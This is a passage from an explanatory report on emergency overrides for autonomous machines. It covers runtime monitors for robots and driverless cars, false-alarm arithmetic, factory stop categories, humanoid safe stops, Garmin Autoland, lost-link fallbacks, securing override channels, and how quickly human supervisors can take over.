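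Jäger and colleagues combined the two methods. Before the robot moved, they divided the possible bends in its path into narrow bands and calculated a recoverable region for each band. The calculations took a laptop about 100 minutes for each version of the backup controller. In operation, the monitor estimated which bends lay ahead and accepted only states that were recoverable in all of them. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within the 50 milliseconds available for each command.

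The robot also had two backup controllers. The slower one could recover from more situations, and the faster one brought the robot back to its path sooner. With both available, the main controller could take the robot a few centimetres further off its path before the monitor intervened. In simulation, the average distance at intervention was 44 cm with both backups, compared with 41 cm and 39 cm with only one or the other.

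The tests on the real robot were more revealing. In an idealised simulation, the monitor needed to look ahead only 0.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 1 m of its path in all 4,000 runs despite a main controller that deliberately steered the wrong way. The real robot, driving in circles with similar faults, needed much earlier switching:

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Takeovers | Times the robot broke the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
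|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The calculated region left out physical effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Jäger and colleagues compensated by lengthening the look-ahead until the violations stopped, so their final margin came from trial and error and is unproven. In a final test, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot around an urban track three times. The monitor looked ahead 0.6 seconds and intervened about once per run, and the robot never strayed more than 41 cm.

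### Guarding perception and whole missions

An override that monitors only position and speed will not help a driverless car that has failed to detect an obstacle. Perception Simplex adds a second obstacle detector that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Engineers can prove that this detector will find any obstacle above a certain height at a given distance, which sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the main system misses such an obstacle, the backup system brakes the car to a full stop.

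The backup has no lane information, so it may stop for a parked vehicle that the car would have passed safely. Safety standards normally forbid the backup from relying on machine-learning outputs, but Bansal and colleagues argue for an exception. Their version lets the backup use the main system's lane detection, so it brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away.

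Each design had ten simulated runs per scenario. With an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, the unprotected system crashed every time, while Perception Simplex and the new design always stopped. When the obstacle was in the next lane, Perception Simplex completed the route in one run out of ten and the new design in seven, and neither crashed.

Bansal and colleagues argue that relying on lane detection adds little risk to the backup, because a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. They acknowledge that if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, their design is riskier than Perception Simplex, though still no riskier than having no backup. Their proof treats the two functions as independent because neither uses the other's output. But low sun could blind both at once, and the proof assumes that all sensors work. It also assumes that obstacles don't move, which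 excludes a pedestrian stepping into the road.

A second idea in the same paper is to send the main system a correction before overriding it. The backup reports the obstacle it has found, and the main system gets one chance to propose a safe route. In a separate simulation, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way, where a plain override would have ended in a stop. This works only if the main system replans before the car reaches the point where it has to brake.

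*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends monitoring to the whole journey. A command can be safe for the next few seconds and still ruin the mission, for example by skipping a required checkpoint, entering a restricted area or leaving too little fuel to finish. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects commands that would lead to a collision or a failed mission. Across 108 simulated journeys with faulty commands, its success rate was 73%, compared with 44% for an ordinary Simplex monitor, which detected none of the mission faults. The new monitor also overrode the planner about four times as often.

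That is a useful result, but it stretches the meaning of "emergency". Entering a restricted area might put people in immediate danger, whereas missing a checkpoint usually won't. If a supervisor overrides the unit for any threat to the mission, that is ordinary management by exception, and the unit loses much of the local control that an emergency-only design is supposed to protect.

### The base-rate problem

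Even an accurate trigger can be wrong most of the times it fires, because emergencies are rare. Suppose an aircraft type has one emergency in every 10,000 flight hours. Its monitor detects 99% of emergencies and has a 0.1% chance of firing by mistake in any hour without one.

Over 10,000 hours, the monitor will on average fire 0.99 times for a real emergency and about 10 times for nothing. The share of activations that are real is therefore 0.99 / (0.99 + 10), or about 9%. Better detection barely changes this, as the second row below shows:

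| Emergencies | Detection rate | False alarms per hour | Share of activations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 99% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 100% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 99% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 hours | 99% | 0.1% | 91% |

Cutting a monitor's false-alarm rate by 90% greatly increases the share of its alarms that are real, and so does using the same monitor where emergencies are more common. A trigger with a good record in a dangerous setting may therefore perform badly in a safe one.

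False alarms matter more for an automatic override than for a warning light, because each one moves the aircraft. Waiting until the last moment when recovery is still possible also reduces false alarms, since most apparent emergencies end before then, when the pilot pulls up or the car's own brakes come on.

### Weighing nuisance against missed emergencies

A designer can treat the choice as a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, M the harm from missing a real emergency and N the harm from a nuisance activation. If an override always works when it is needed, it should fire when:

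**p × M > (1 − p) × N**

This is the same as p > N / (M + N). If a crash is 999 times as bad as an unnecessary pull-up, the override should fire whenever the probability of a crash exceeds 0.1%. On this reasoning alone, a fighter's computer should pull up even when a crash is very unlikely.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their aims differently. Skoog lists three rules in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
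2. Do not impede the pilot in carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Under the first rule, the system may take over only with "reasonable certainty that it will not make the situation worse". Saving the aircraft is the third priority, even though the system was built to do that.

This order makes sense because nearly all flying is safe without an override, so a faulty one could cause new accidents, for instance by pulling the aircraft into the path of another. Fighter pilots also fly low on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them up would make part of their job impossible. Ocho's instructor valued testing that made sure the software was "not going to interfere with what we're trying to do".

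Nuisance activations can also reduce the number of rescues, because pilots who lose trust in a system may turn it off. Suppose a sensitive version detects 99% of emergencies, but pilots switch it off on one flight in ten because of nuisance activations. If emergencies are equally likely on every flight, it catches about 89% of them, fewer than a less sensitive version that detects 95% and always stays on. The simple formula leaves out this effect because it treats each activation as having no influence on later flights.

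Similar arithmetic applies to small improvements in detection. Suppose that raising the detection rate of the monitor in the base-rate example from 99% to 99.9% would double its false alarms, from 10 to 20 per 10,000 hours. There would be about 1,100 more nuisance activations for each additional emergency caught, so the change is worthwhile only if a missed emergency is more than 1,100 times as harmful as a nuisance activation.

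The order of priorities depends on how much harm an unnecessary override does. Stopping a factory robot needlessly may delay production by a few seconds, but a worker could lose an arm if the override fails to fire when it should. It makes sense for factory robots to put prevention first and accept many needless stops.

Sometimes a single setting controls the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. Jäger and colleagues' monitor used a series of points along the path to estimate how sharply it was bending. With few points, errors in the data looked like sharp bends and triggered needless takeovers. Using many points smoothed out the errors but could hide a real bend. They chose the larger number for the physical robot to reduce false alarms, accepting some risk of missing a bend.

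### Where the rule fails

The last-moment rule covers only the dangers that its designers included. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain, so it does not protect against collisions with other aircraft. A separate system does, but its manoeuvre could fly the aircraft into the ground. Thuloweit describes a project to combine the two so that the system for avoiding aircraft also accounts for terrain. Each added danger makes the recoverable region smaller, and two dangers together may leave no safe manoeuvre.

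Bad data can also keep an override from firing. On 6 January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea. Taiwan had not yet fitted its F-16Vs with Auto GCAS, and the accident renewed public pressure to do so. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews that people shouldn't blame the crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot act if that computer has failed. Under the "do no harm" rule, the system also checks its inputs and does not act if they are doubtful, so its designers deliberately accepted that it would miss some emergencies.

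The rule is least useful when recognising an emergency takes judgement, because it requires a measurable limit, such as the ground or the edge of a path, and a backup action that is known to be safe. An air-defence crew may have neither. Holding fire on a hostile aircraft could get the crew killed, but firing on an airliner would kill everyone aboard. The crew can't work out which action is safe from speed and position until somebody has identified the aircraft. Identification takes time, and as in the dive, a supervisor who needs more time has to start earlier, with less evidence.

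## What should the unit do when it is overridden or cut off?

Every override leaves the unit in a fallback state, where it stays until somebody decides what it should do next. For many machines, the right fallback is to stop. But a driverless car that stops in the road can hold up an ambulance, and a walking robot that loses power falls over. Designers face the same choice for a unit that loses contact with its supervisor, because it has to reach a fallback state without instructions.

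### Three ways to stop a factory machine

Factories have the most settled rules. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and the same manufacturer's *Glossary*, they work like this on a robot arm:

| Category | Power | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Every joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path |
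| 1 | Stays on until the arm has stopped, then goes off | The arm slows down along its path |
| 2 | Stays on throughout | The arm slows down along its path and then holds its position |

A category 0 stop doesn't depend on the computer that steers the arm, so Universal Robots uses it for faults in the safety-related parts of the control system. The drawback is that the arm moves less predictably. Cutting the power may not end the danger immediately, because a heavy machine can coast. Schneider Electric, in *Definitions*, warns users to keep everyone out of the area until the machine has stopped.

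According to Universal Robots, the red emergency button on its arms triggers a category 1 stop. A light curtain, which detects anyone who breaks a row of beams, typically triggers a category 2 stop, after which the arm can resume work quickly. This seems to conflict with *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, which rules out category 2 for any shutdown in danger. The difference matters less if a stronger stop backs up the category 2 stop. On a Universal Robots arm, the safety system monitors the standstill and triggers a category 1 or 0 stop if it detects a fault.

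### When cutting the power is the hazard

Cutting the power to a walking robot makes it fall, but the usual standards assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Their team at Siemens had a humanoid robot carry small cubes around a 3 m by 1.5 m workspace. If somebody breaks the light curtain on the open side, a safety controller sends a wireless stop command, and the robot's own software brings it to a balanced stand.

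In a conventional Siemens emergency stop, two heavy-duty switches cut the power. Engineers can calculate that this pair will fail dangerously about once in 690 million hours. The humanoid's balancing software replaces those switches, and nobody has a comparable figure for it.

The humanoid also needs time to stop. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, it has to put that foot down first, and braking too hard can tip it over. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it the robot's own movement. The standard for placing light curtains assumes people walk at 1.6 m/s, so a person could cover about 1.8 m in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the workspace. The robot might also be walking towards the person, so the team restricted its speed and route.

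Whether a stop succeeds depends on what the robot is doing when the command arrives. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) treated the stopping routine as a backup controller and estimated the states from which it can stop the robot safely. They ran the routine from many simulated states, recorded whether the robot ended up standing safely, and trained a neural network to predict the outcome. The network can also trigger a stop when the predicted chance of success falls below a set level.

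For states outside that region, *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a different fallback, in which the joints only damp the movement and the robot goes down. The robot tries to stay upright only if two separate estimates have both been favourable over several consecutive readings. In simulation, the stopping routine brought the robot to an upright stop from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states based on recordings of human movement.

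The rule for choosing between an upright stop and a damped fall was cautious. It approved a stop in 3.89% of the states where stopping would fail, and 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If both figures come from the same runs, the rule must also have rejected about a third of the states from which the robot could have stopped upright. That is sensible if a failed stop does much more harm than a damped fall, but an unnecessary fall is also a hazard when the robot is next to a worker.

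### Where a driverless car can stop

The equivalent for a driverless car is the minimal risk condition, a stable state with an acceptable remaining risk when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Sun and colleagues give the example of pulling over to the roadside. This usually obstructs traffic less than stopping in the lane, but the car's sensors and steering must work well enough to get it there, and either may have failed.

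Pulling over can also do harm. In 2023 a driverless car from General Motors' Cruise stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit and the company eventually shut down, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports.

The outage in that headline happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 that day. But a car occasionally requests confirmation from remote staff before it proceeds. So many requests came in at once that the answers were late, and cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on.

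GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 robotaxi stops of two minutes or longer. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters heading to the substation. People had to clear about 60 cars from the roads by hand.

Stopping to ask for help is reasonable for one car on a quiet street but fails when a single cause stops many cars at once. Missy Cummings, one of the two researchers behind the four-drone experiment, wants regulators to require backup remote operations for such events. Giving the cars more local control would also help, since fewer of them would need to ask for help. Waymo said its confirmation process dated from its early deployment.

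A fallback state also has to last as long as the problem does. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars sat in San Francisco traffic for so long that some ran out of battery, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Tow trucks had to remove some of the cars.

### Machines that have to keep moving

An aircraft's fallback has to be a manoeuvre or a landing. Auto GCAS pulls a fighter clear of the ground and then returns control to the pilot. If the pilot stays unconscious, the aircraft needs a system that can also find an airport and land.

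When a spacecraft's onboard computer detects a serious fault, it enters a safe mode, in which it suspends scientific work, switches off nonessential equipment, turns the solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. This works well on a long cruise, when little is urgent, but it could ruin the mission during the engine burn that puts a probe into orbit around a planet, because the probe might fly past and never return. For such moments, engineers usually program the computer to recover from faults and carry on.

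A rocket that veers off course may threaten a town and be impossible to steer back. Its fallback is flight termination, which shuts down the engines or breaks the rocket up while the debris can still fall on an empty area. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground tracks the rocket and sends the command. Some newer rockets carry a computer that automatically terminates the flight if the rocket's position goes outside limits loaded before launch.

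The onboard computer reacts faster than an officer and needs no radio link, but it will act on position data that an officer might doubt. Flight termination destroys the unit to protect people on the ground, so an unnecessary activation destroys a working rocket. If a crew is aboard, an escape system has to carry them clear first.

### Giving control back

After an emergency stop in a factory, a person usually decides when work resumes. In Ding and colleagues' design, the robot stays stopped until the operator clears the light curtain or releases the emergency button, and then confirms the restart on a control panel.

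OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot continued its program and struck the worker. The sensor was working correctly, but its signal did not indicate whether the worker had moved away.

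If a monitor corrects a robot's course several times an hour, returning control can't wait for a person each time. The monitor has to do it automatically and, as with the delivery robot, at a tighter limit than the one for taking over. Suppose the monitor takes over when the robot is 60 cm from its path and also returns control at 60 cm. If the position reading is off by up to 3 cm either way, control of a robot standing at 60 cm could switch back and forth many times a second. If the monitor returns control only at 40 cm, the robot has to move at least 14 cm between the two switches, from 57 cm to 43 cm, even with the worst errors.

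A wider gap prevents more of this switching but keeps the unit under its backup controller for longer. It also doesn't fix the original fault, so a main controller that steered the unit off its path may do so again as soon as it regains control. The designer can therefore limit the number of automatic returns. For example, after three takeovers in a minute, the backup could keep control until a person has checked the unit.

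### When the pilot and the automatic system disagree

Pilots want the final say over their aircraft, and the engineers testing an early version of Auto GCAS at first let them override it at any time, but changed their minds after flight tests. Skoog, quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, recalled that an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude if the pilot steered the wrong way for 0.3 seconds. In the 30-degree dive described earlier, the aircraft would lose about 30 m (100 feet) from a 0.3-second delay alone, and pushing the nose down would also make the dive steeper.

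The engineers compromised. During a recovery, the pilot can pull up harder, within limits, but can't roll or yaw the aircraft. The pilot can also cancel the recovery by pressing a switch on the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. A startled pilot is therefore unlikely to spoil the recovery by accident, but one who is sure the computer is wrong can still stop it.

Autoland, made by the American avionics company Garmin, gives the pilot only two options, leaving it on or cancelling it. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It then chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a halt and shuts down the engines. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* dates its first certification to May 2020.

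Autoland's first full use in an emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed it safely. On the way, it broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio in a synthetic voice, although both pilots were conscious.

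The pilots could have cancelled Autoland but chose not to. Thurber, in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, quotes the operator's reasons, which included cloud, icing, mountains, the unexplained loss of pressure and the system's all-or-nothing design. The operator said the pilots monitored the landing and were ready to take over if anything malfunctioned.

According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, Garmin and the regulators assumed when Autoland was certified that the crew would be unable to fly. A crash would then be likely without the system, so the regulators accepted lower reliability than they require of airliners' automatic landing systems.

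Garmin hasn't published the figure, but invented numbers show why the assumption matters. Suppose Autoland lands safely 99 times in 100 and a conscious crew does so 999 times in 1,000. Autoland would save nearly every flight with an unconscious crew, but using it in place of a conscious crew would cause ten times as many crashes. The King Air's pilots were less likely to land safely than on an ordinary day, so their choice to leave the landing to Autoland may still have been safer.

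The design also made supervision difficult. Autoland can't abandon a landing and try again, and the flight manual supplement didn't mention this. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Another voice explained that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. According to The Air Current, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had gone wrong, whether or not they had the information to supervise it properly.

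All-or-nothing control has an advantage. Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told The Air Current that automating a whole function is generally safer because it leaves fewer chances for errors between person and machine, such as a pilot misreading which mode the autopilot is in. More than 2,500 aircraft now carry Autoland, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts only one recorded activation in a real emergency. That activation succeeded, but one case is far too few to estimate how often the system would fail.

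### When the link fails

A lost link leaves the supervisor unable to override the unit, and often unable to see what it is doing. The unit needs a plan from before contact broke. There are five basic options, each with its own hazard:

| What the unit does | When it suits | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Continues its task | Stopping partway would be dangerous | Nobody can call it off if circumstances change |
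| Loiters | The link will probably return soon | It uses up fuel and may obstruct other traffic |
| Returns to base | A clear route home exists | The route may have become unsafe, or may lead an enemy to the base |
| Stops or lands | A standstill is safe where it is | It may block a road, land on people or fall into the wrong hands |
| Disables itself | Capture or uncontrolled movement would be worse than losing it | A brief radio fault can destroy a working machine |

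Designers can combine these options in sequence. A drone might loiter in case the link recovers, then fly home by a fixed route, and land early if it runs short of fuel. If it has fuel for 60 minutes, needs 25 to get home and must keep 10 in reserve, it can loiter for at most 25 minutes.

Other people also need to know the plan. The tower controller couldn't direct the King Air, but its automatic broadcasts gave the runway and the minutes until landing, and the controller kept other aircraft out of the way. A drone that responded differently each time it lost its link would be much harder to avoid.

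Stopping was the obvious choice for the humanoid in its small workspace. Ding and colleagues broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials.

A naval drone that loses contact may have to continue its mission. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) proposes writing mission orders in a form that people can read and software can check for contradictions before departure. It concludes that people can keep control of such drones over long distances and through gaps in communication. This control is limited, because a commander who has lost contact can't correct an order that turns out to be wrong.

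Brutzman and colleagues describe a scenario in which an enemy makes a hospital ship give off a warship's radio signals, and drones attack it if they react immediately. The researchers prevent this by requiring a person to confirm what the target is and to authorise lethal force. A drone without a link can't get that confirmation, so it would have to hold fire.

### Permission that expires

Under command by negation, permission to act lasts until somebody revokes it, so a unit that loses its link still has permission. Alternatively, permission can expire unless the supervisor, or a computer acting for the supervisor, keeps renewing it. If the renewals stop, the unit enters its fallback state. A unit can have both kinds of permission, so that a drone can still fly home after its permission to attack has expired.

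The designer has to decide how long the unit should wait for a renewal. Suppose a drone flying at 20 m/s should receive one every 0.1 seconds, or 36,000 an hour, and aborts its task after missing *k* in a row. If interference destroys each message independently with probability *p*, the number of needless aborts is roughly:

**aborts per hour ≈ 36,000 × (1 − p) × pᵏ**

An abort happens when one message gets through and the next *k* do not. The table compares interference that destroys 10% and 30% of messages:

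| Missed renewals before aborting | Timeout | Distance flown without control | Aborts per hour, 10% lost | Aborts per hour, 30% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 seconds | 4 m | 324 | 2,268 |
| 3 | 0.3 seconds | 6 m | 32 | 680 |
| 5 | 0.5 seconds | 10 m | 0.3 | 61 |
| 10 | 1 second | 20 m | 0.000003 | 0.15 |

The drone could hardly do any work with the shortest timeout. With the longest, it would abort needlessly about once every seven hours even under heavy interference, but it could fly 20 m after the link failed.

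The surroundings limit how long the timeout can be. If the drone may come within 50 m of a crowd and needs 30 m to stop, it has 20 m to spare, which allows a timeout of 1 second. A slower drone or a greater distance from the crowd would allow a longer timeout.

Real interference often comes in bursts, which the formula doesn't cover. If a building blocks the signal for two seconds once an hour, a unit using any timeout in the table will abort every time. The designer therefore has to measure how long interruptions last as well as how many messages get lost. Ding and colleagues kept their humanoid within range of a single wireless access point because switching access points would have interrupted the signal and required a longer timeout.

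By jamming the link, an enemy can stop a unit whose permission expires, or prevent the supervisor from recalling one whose permission lasts until revoked. For a delivery drone over a city, an unwanted stop is usually the smaller harm, but a military commander may prefer to let a reconnaissance drone continue, since otherwise the enemy could end its mission just by jamming it.

### Securing the override channel

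If a stop command has to pass through the software it is supposed to stop, one fault can disable both. A separate receiver, power supply and processor for the override reduce that risk.

Complete independence isn't always possible. The humanoid receives its stop command on the ordinary onboard computer that also runs its balancing software. Even with a fully separate receiver, the robot would need that software to stay on its feet.

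The unit also has to check where a command came from, whether anyone has altered it and whether it is current. The industrial protocol in Ding and colleagues' system numbers its messages, checks them for errors and detects when they stop arriving. These checks catch accidental faults well, but the unit needs cryptographic proof of the sender's identity to guard against deliberate forgery. Brutzman and colleagues recommend digital signatures and encryption for orders to naval drones, and suggest a shared record that would reveal missing messages.

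No design can guarantee that a radio message will arrive. Separate links on different frequencies are harder to block all at once, but the unit still needs an acceptable fallback for when nothing gets through.

False stop commands are the opposite danger. A forged command to a factory robot may halt production for a few minutes, whereas one that shut down an aircraft's engines could kill everyone aboard. Designers can limit the damage by restricting what remote commands can do. If the strongest command a drone accepts over the radio is to fly home and land, a forger can end its mission but can't make it fall from the sky.

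Commands to a whole fleet need particular care. The San Francisco blackout gave an idea of what could happen if a false command halted every driverless car in a city. An operator could require a second person's approval to stop the fleet but let any remote staff member stop a single car.

Strict checks can also block a genuine override in an emergency, for instance because a digital key has expired. The emergency stop button on a factory wall has no password because a person caught in the machine can't wait for someone to enter one, and the building's locked doors keep most strangers away from the button. A remote stop command has no such physical protection, so it needs authentication that finishes within the time the emergency allows.

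## Can a human supervisor step in in time?

Before a human override can take effect, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. The machine then needs time to respond. The override works only if:

**noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + machine response ≤ time available**

The time available varies widely. The diving aircraft from the earlier calculation descends 100 m every second in its 30-degree dive and needs 137 m to pull out. If it enters the dive at a height of 600 m, the pull-up has to begin within (600 − 137) / 100 ≈ 4.6 seconds.

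An automated car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) can leave its driver about as little time to step in. Suppose it detects a stationary lorry 200 m ahead and alerts its driver to take over. Braking at 7 m/s² takes 30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 64 m, so the driver has (200 − 64) / 30 ≈ 4.5 seconds before braking must begin. If a driverless taxi stops at a junction and requests help, its supervisor may have two minutes before traffic backs up badly.

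The times for the separate steps below are invented, but they show where the seconds go:

| Step | Supervisor of a diving aircraft | Driver of an automated car | Remote helper of a stopped taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 s | 0.7 s | 20 s |
| Understanding | 1 s | 1.5 s | 30 s |
| Deciding | 1 s | 0.5 s | 10 s |
| Acting | 1 s | 0.8 s | 5 s |
| Machine response | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 5 s |
| **Total** | **5.5 s** | **3.8 s** | **70 s** |
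| **Available** | **4.6 s** | **4.5 s** | **120 s** |

The aircraft's supervisor is almost a second too late. Faster controls wouldn't help, because the human steps alone take 5 seconds. An alarm that cut the noticing time to half a second would save the aircraft, but it would also produce more false alarms.

The driver has 0.7 seconds to spare, so a driver who takes a second longer will hit the lorry. Designers therefore have to plan for slow drivers as well as average ones, and for drivers who haven't had to intervene for months.

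### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) described the central difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate, including the emergencies. Bainbridge argues that the operator then needs more skill than average, because something unusual has gone wrong, but has had less practice than someone who does the job by hand every day.

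Manual skill fades first. Experienced operators move a plant to a new setting smoothly and in few steps, while inexperienced ones make the output swing by overshooting and correcting. Someone who has watched an automated plant for years may have become inexperienced again. If the output swings after they take over, they also can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own clumsy corrections are the cause.

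Understanding the current situation takes longer still. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran a plant by hand came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly gets no such preparation and must act on very little information.

The automation can also hide the fault. A controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the readings normal until it can compensate no further, and the operator then takes over a plant that is already beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Strauch (2017), in a later paper also titled *Ironies of Automation*, judged the problems still unresolved despite more than three decades of research and accident investigations.

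In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), the engineer Mica Endsley describes the automation conundrum, the best-known modern form of the problem. She argues that adding autonomy to a system and making it more reliable lowers its operators' awareness of the situation and makes them less likely to be able to take over. Her slides for a 2018 talk, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, list several causes: people watch a trusted system less closely, automation can remove feedback they used to get, and people take in less information when they receive it passively than when they are using it.

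The slides also include figures that California requires companies to report on their test cars. Google's driverless cars, later Waymo's, travelled 1,244 miles per disengagement (a switch from automatic to manual driving) in 2015 and 5,596 in 2017. At 200 miles a shift, a test driver would have had one disengagement every 6 shifts in 2015 and one every 28 in 2017.

None of this means that less reliable machines are safer. Suppose an automatic system fails 100 times in a million hours and its supervisor catches 90% of the failures, so that 10 get through. Engineers then make it ten times as reliable:

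| | Failures | Share caught | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| New system, as the designer expects | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| New system, with a less attentive supervisor | 10 | 50% | 5 |

The new system is safer than the old one even if the supervisor catches only half of its failures, but five times as many failures then get through as the designer expected. The conundrum is therefore mainly a warning against safety calculations that assume a supervisor will stay as alert as before.

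### Vigilance, complacency and bias in the laboratory

Norman Mackworth studied vigilance in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial every second. They had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the later half-hours.

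Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work for the claim that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The claim is stronger than Mackworth's figures support, since his volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps after two hours. But they had 24 jumps an hour to keep them in practice, while a supervisor may see only one emergency in several years.

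Complacency is a related failure, where people check an automatic system too rarely because it has worked well so far. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do a flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for engine faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. They caught about 82% of those faults when the system's reliability kept changing, but about 33% when it stayed constant. When watching the engine was their only task, they did well in both conditions.

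The last result shows that the volunteers could monitor the system but turned their attention to other work when they had some. This matters for emergency overrides because supervisors who also write reports, answer calls or look after other machines are likely to do the same.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own judgement or other evidence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could follow or ignore it.

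People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

The sample is far larger than most in this field, and the task resembles a real military decision. But the participants were ordinary members of the public whose errors put no lives at risk, so missile crews may not follow the same curve. The results suggest that a short introduction to AI could make a supervisor more likely to trust it too much, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

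### Taking back the wheel

Hundreds of experiments have measured how fast drivers take over from automated driving. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a takeover request or to an event that called for action, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds.

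Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They responded more slowly if they were holding a device such as a phone or looking at something other than the road.

A driver who responds in 2.7 seconds, with 4.5 seconds available before the lorry, may still not be ready to avoid it. Timing usually stops when the driver first brakes, steers or takes hold of the wheel, and a driver can press the brake without having understood what is ahead. If the right response is to change lanes, the driver also needs to know what is in the next lane. The 2.7 seconds is also an average, so it doesn't show how long the slow responses that cause the crashes take.

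Most of these experiments used simulators. The participants knew they were in a study of automated driving, and many faced several takeovers within an hour. People who have commuted for a year without incident have less reason to expect a takeover.

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across its path. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software failed to work out what she was and where she was going. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the human operator, who had been watching a television programme on a phone and looked back at the road about one second before the impact.

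An attentive driver would have had more time than the driver described in the table. One crash can't show how often operators look away, but in this one the driver took nearly all the available time to notice the hazard. The car had information that could have helped the driver notice it sooner, but didn't give an alert in time for the driver to act.

### Commands to avoid a mid-air collision

Airliners provide much better field data. Most carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft. If it predicts a collision, it issues a command, called a resolution advisory, to climb, descend or level off. Because TCAS detects the threat, assesses it and largely determines the response, the crew mainly has to accept the command and fly it. International standards assume that pilots will begin responding within five seconds.

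EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, analysed a year of radar recordings from western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, report one collision-avoidance command for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every nine years.

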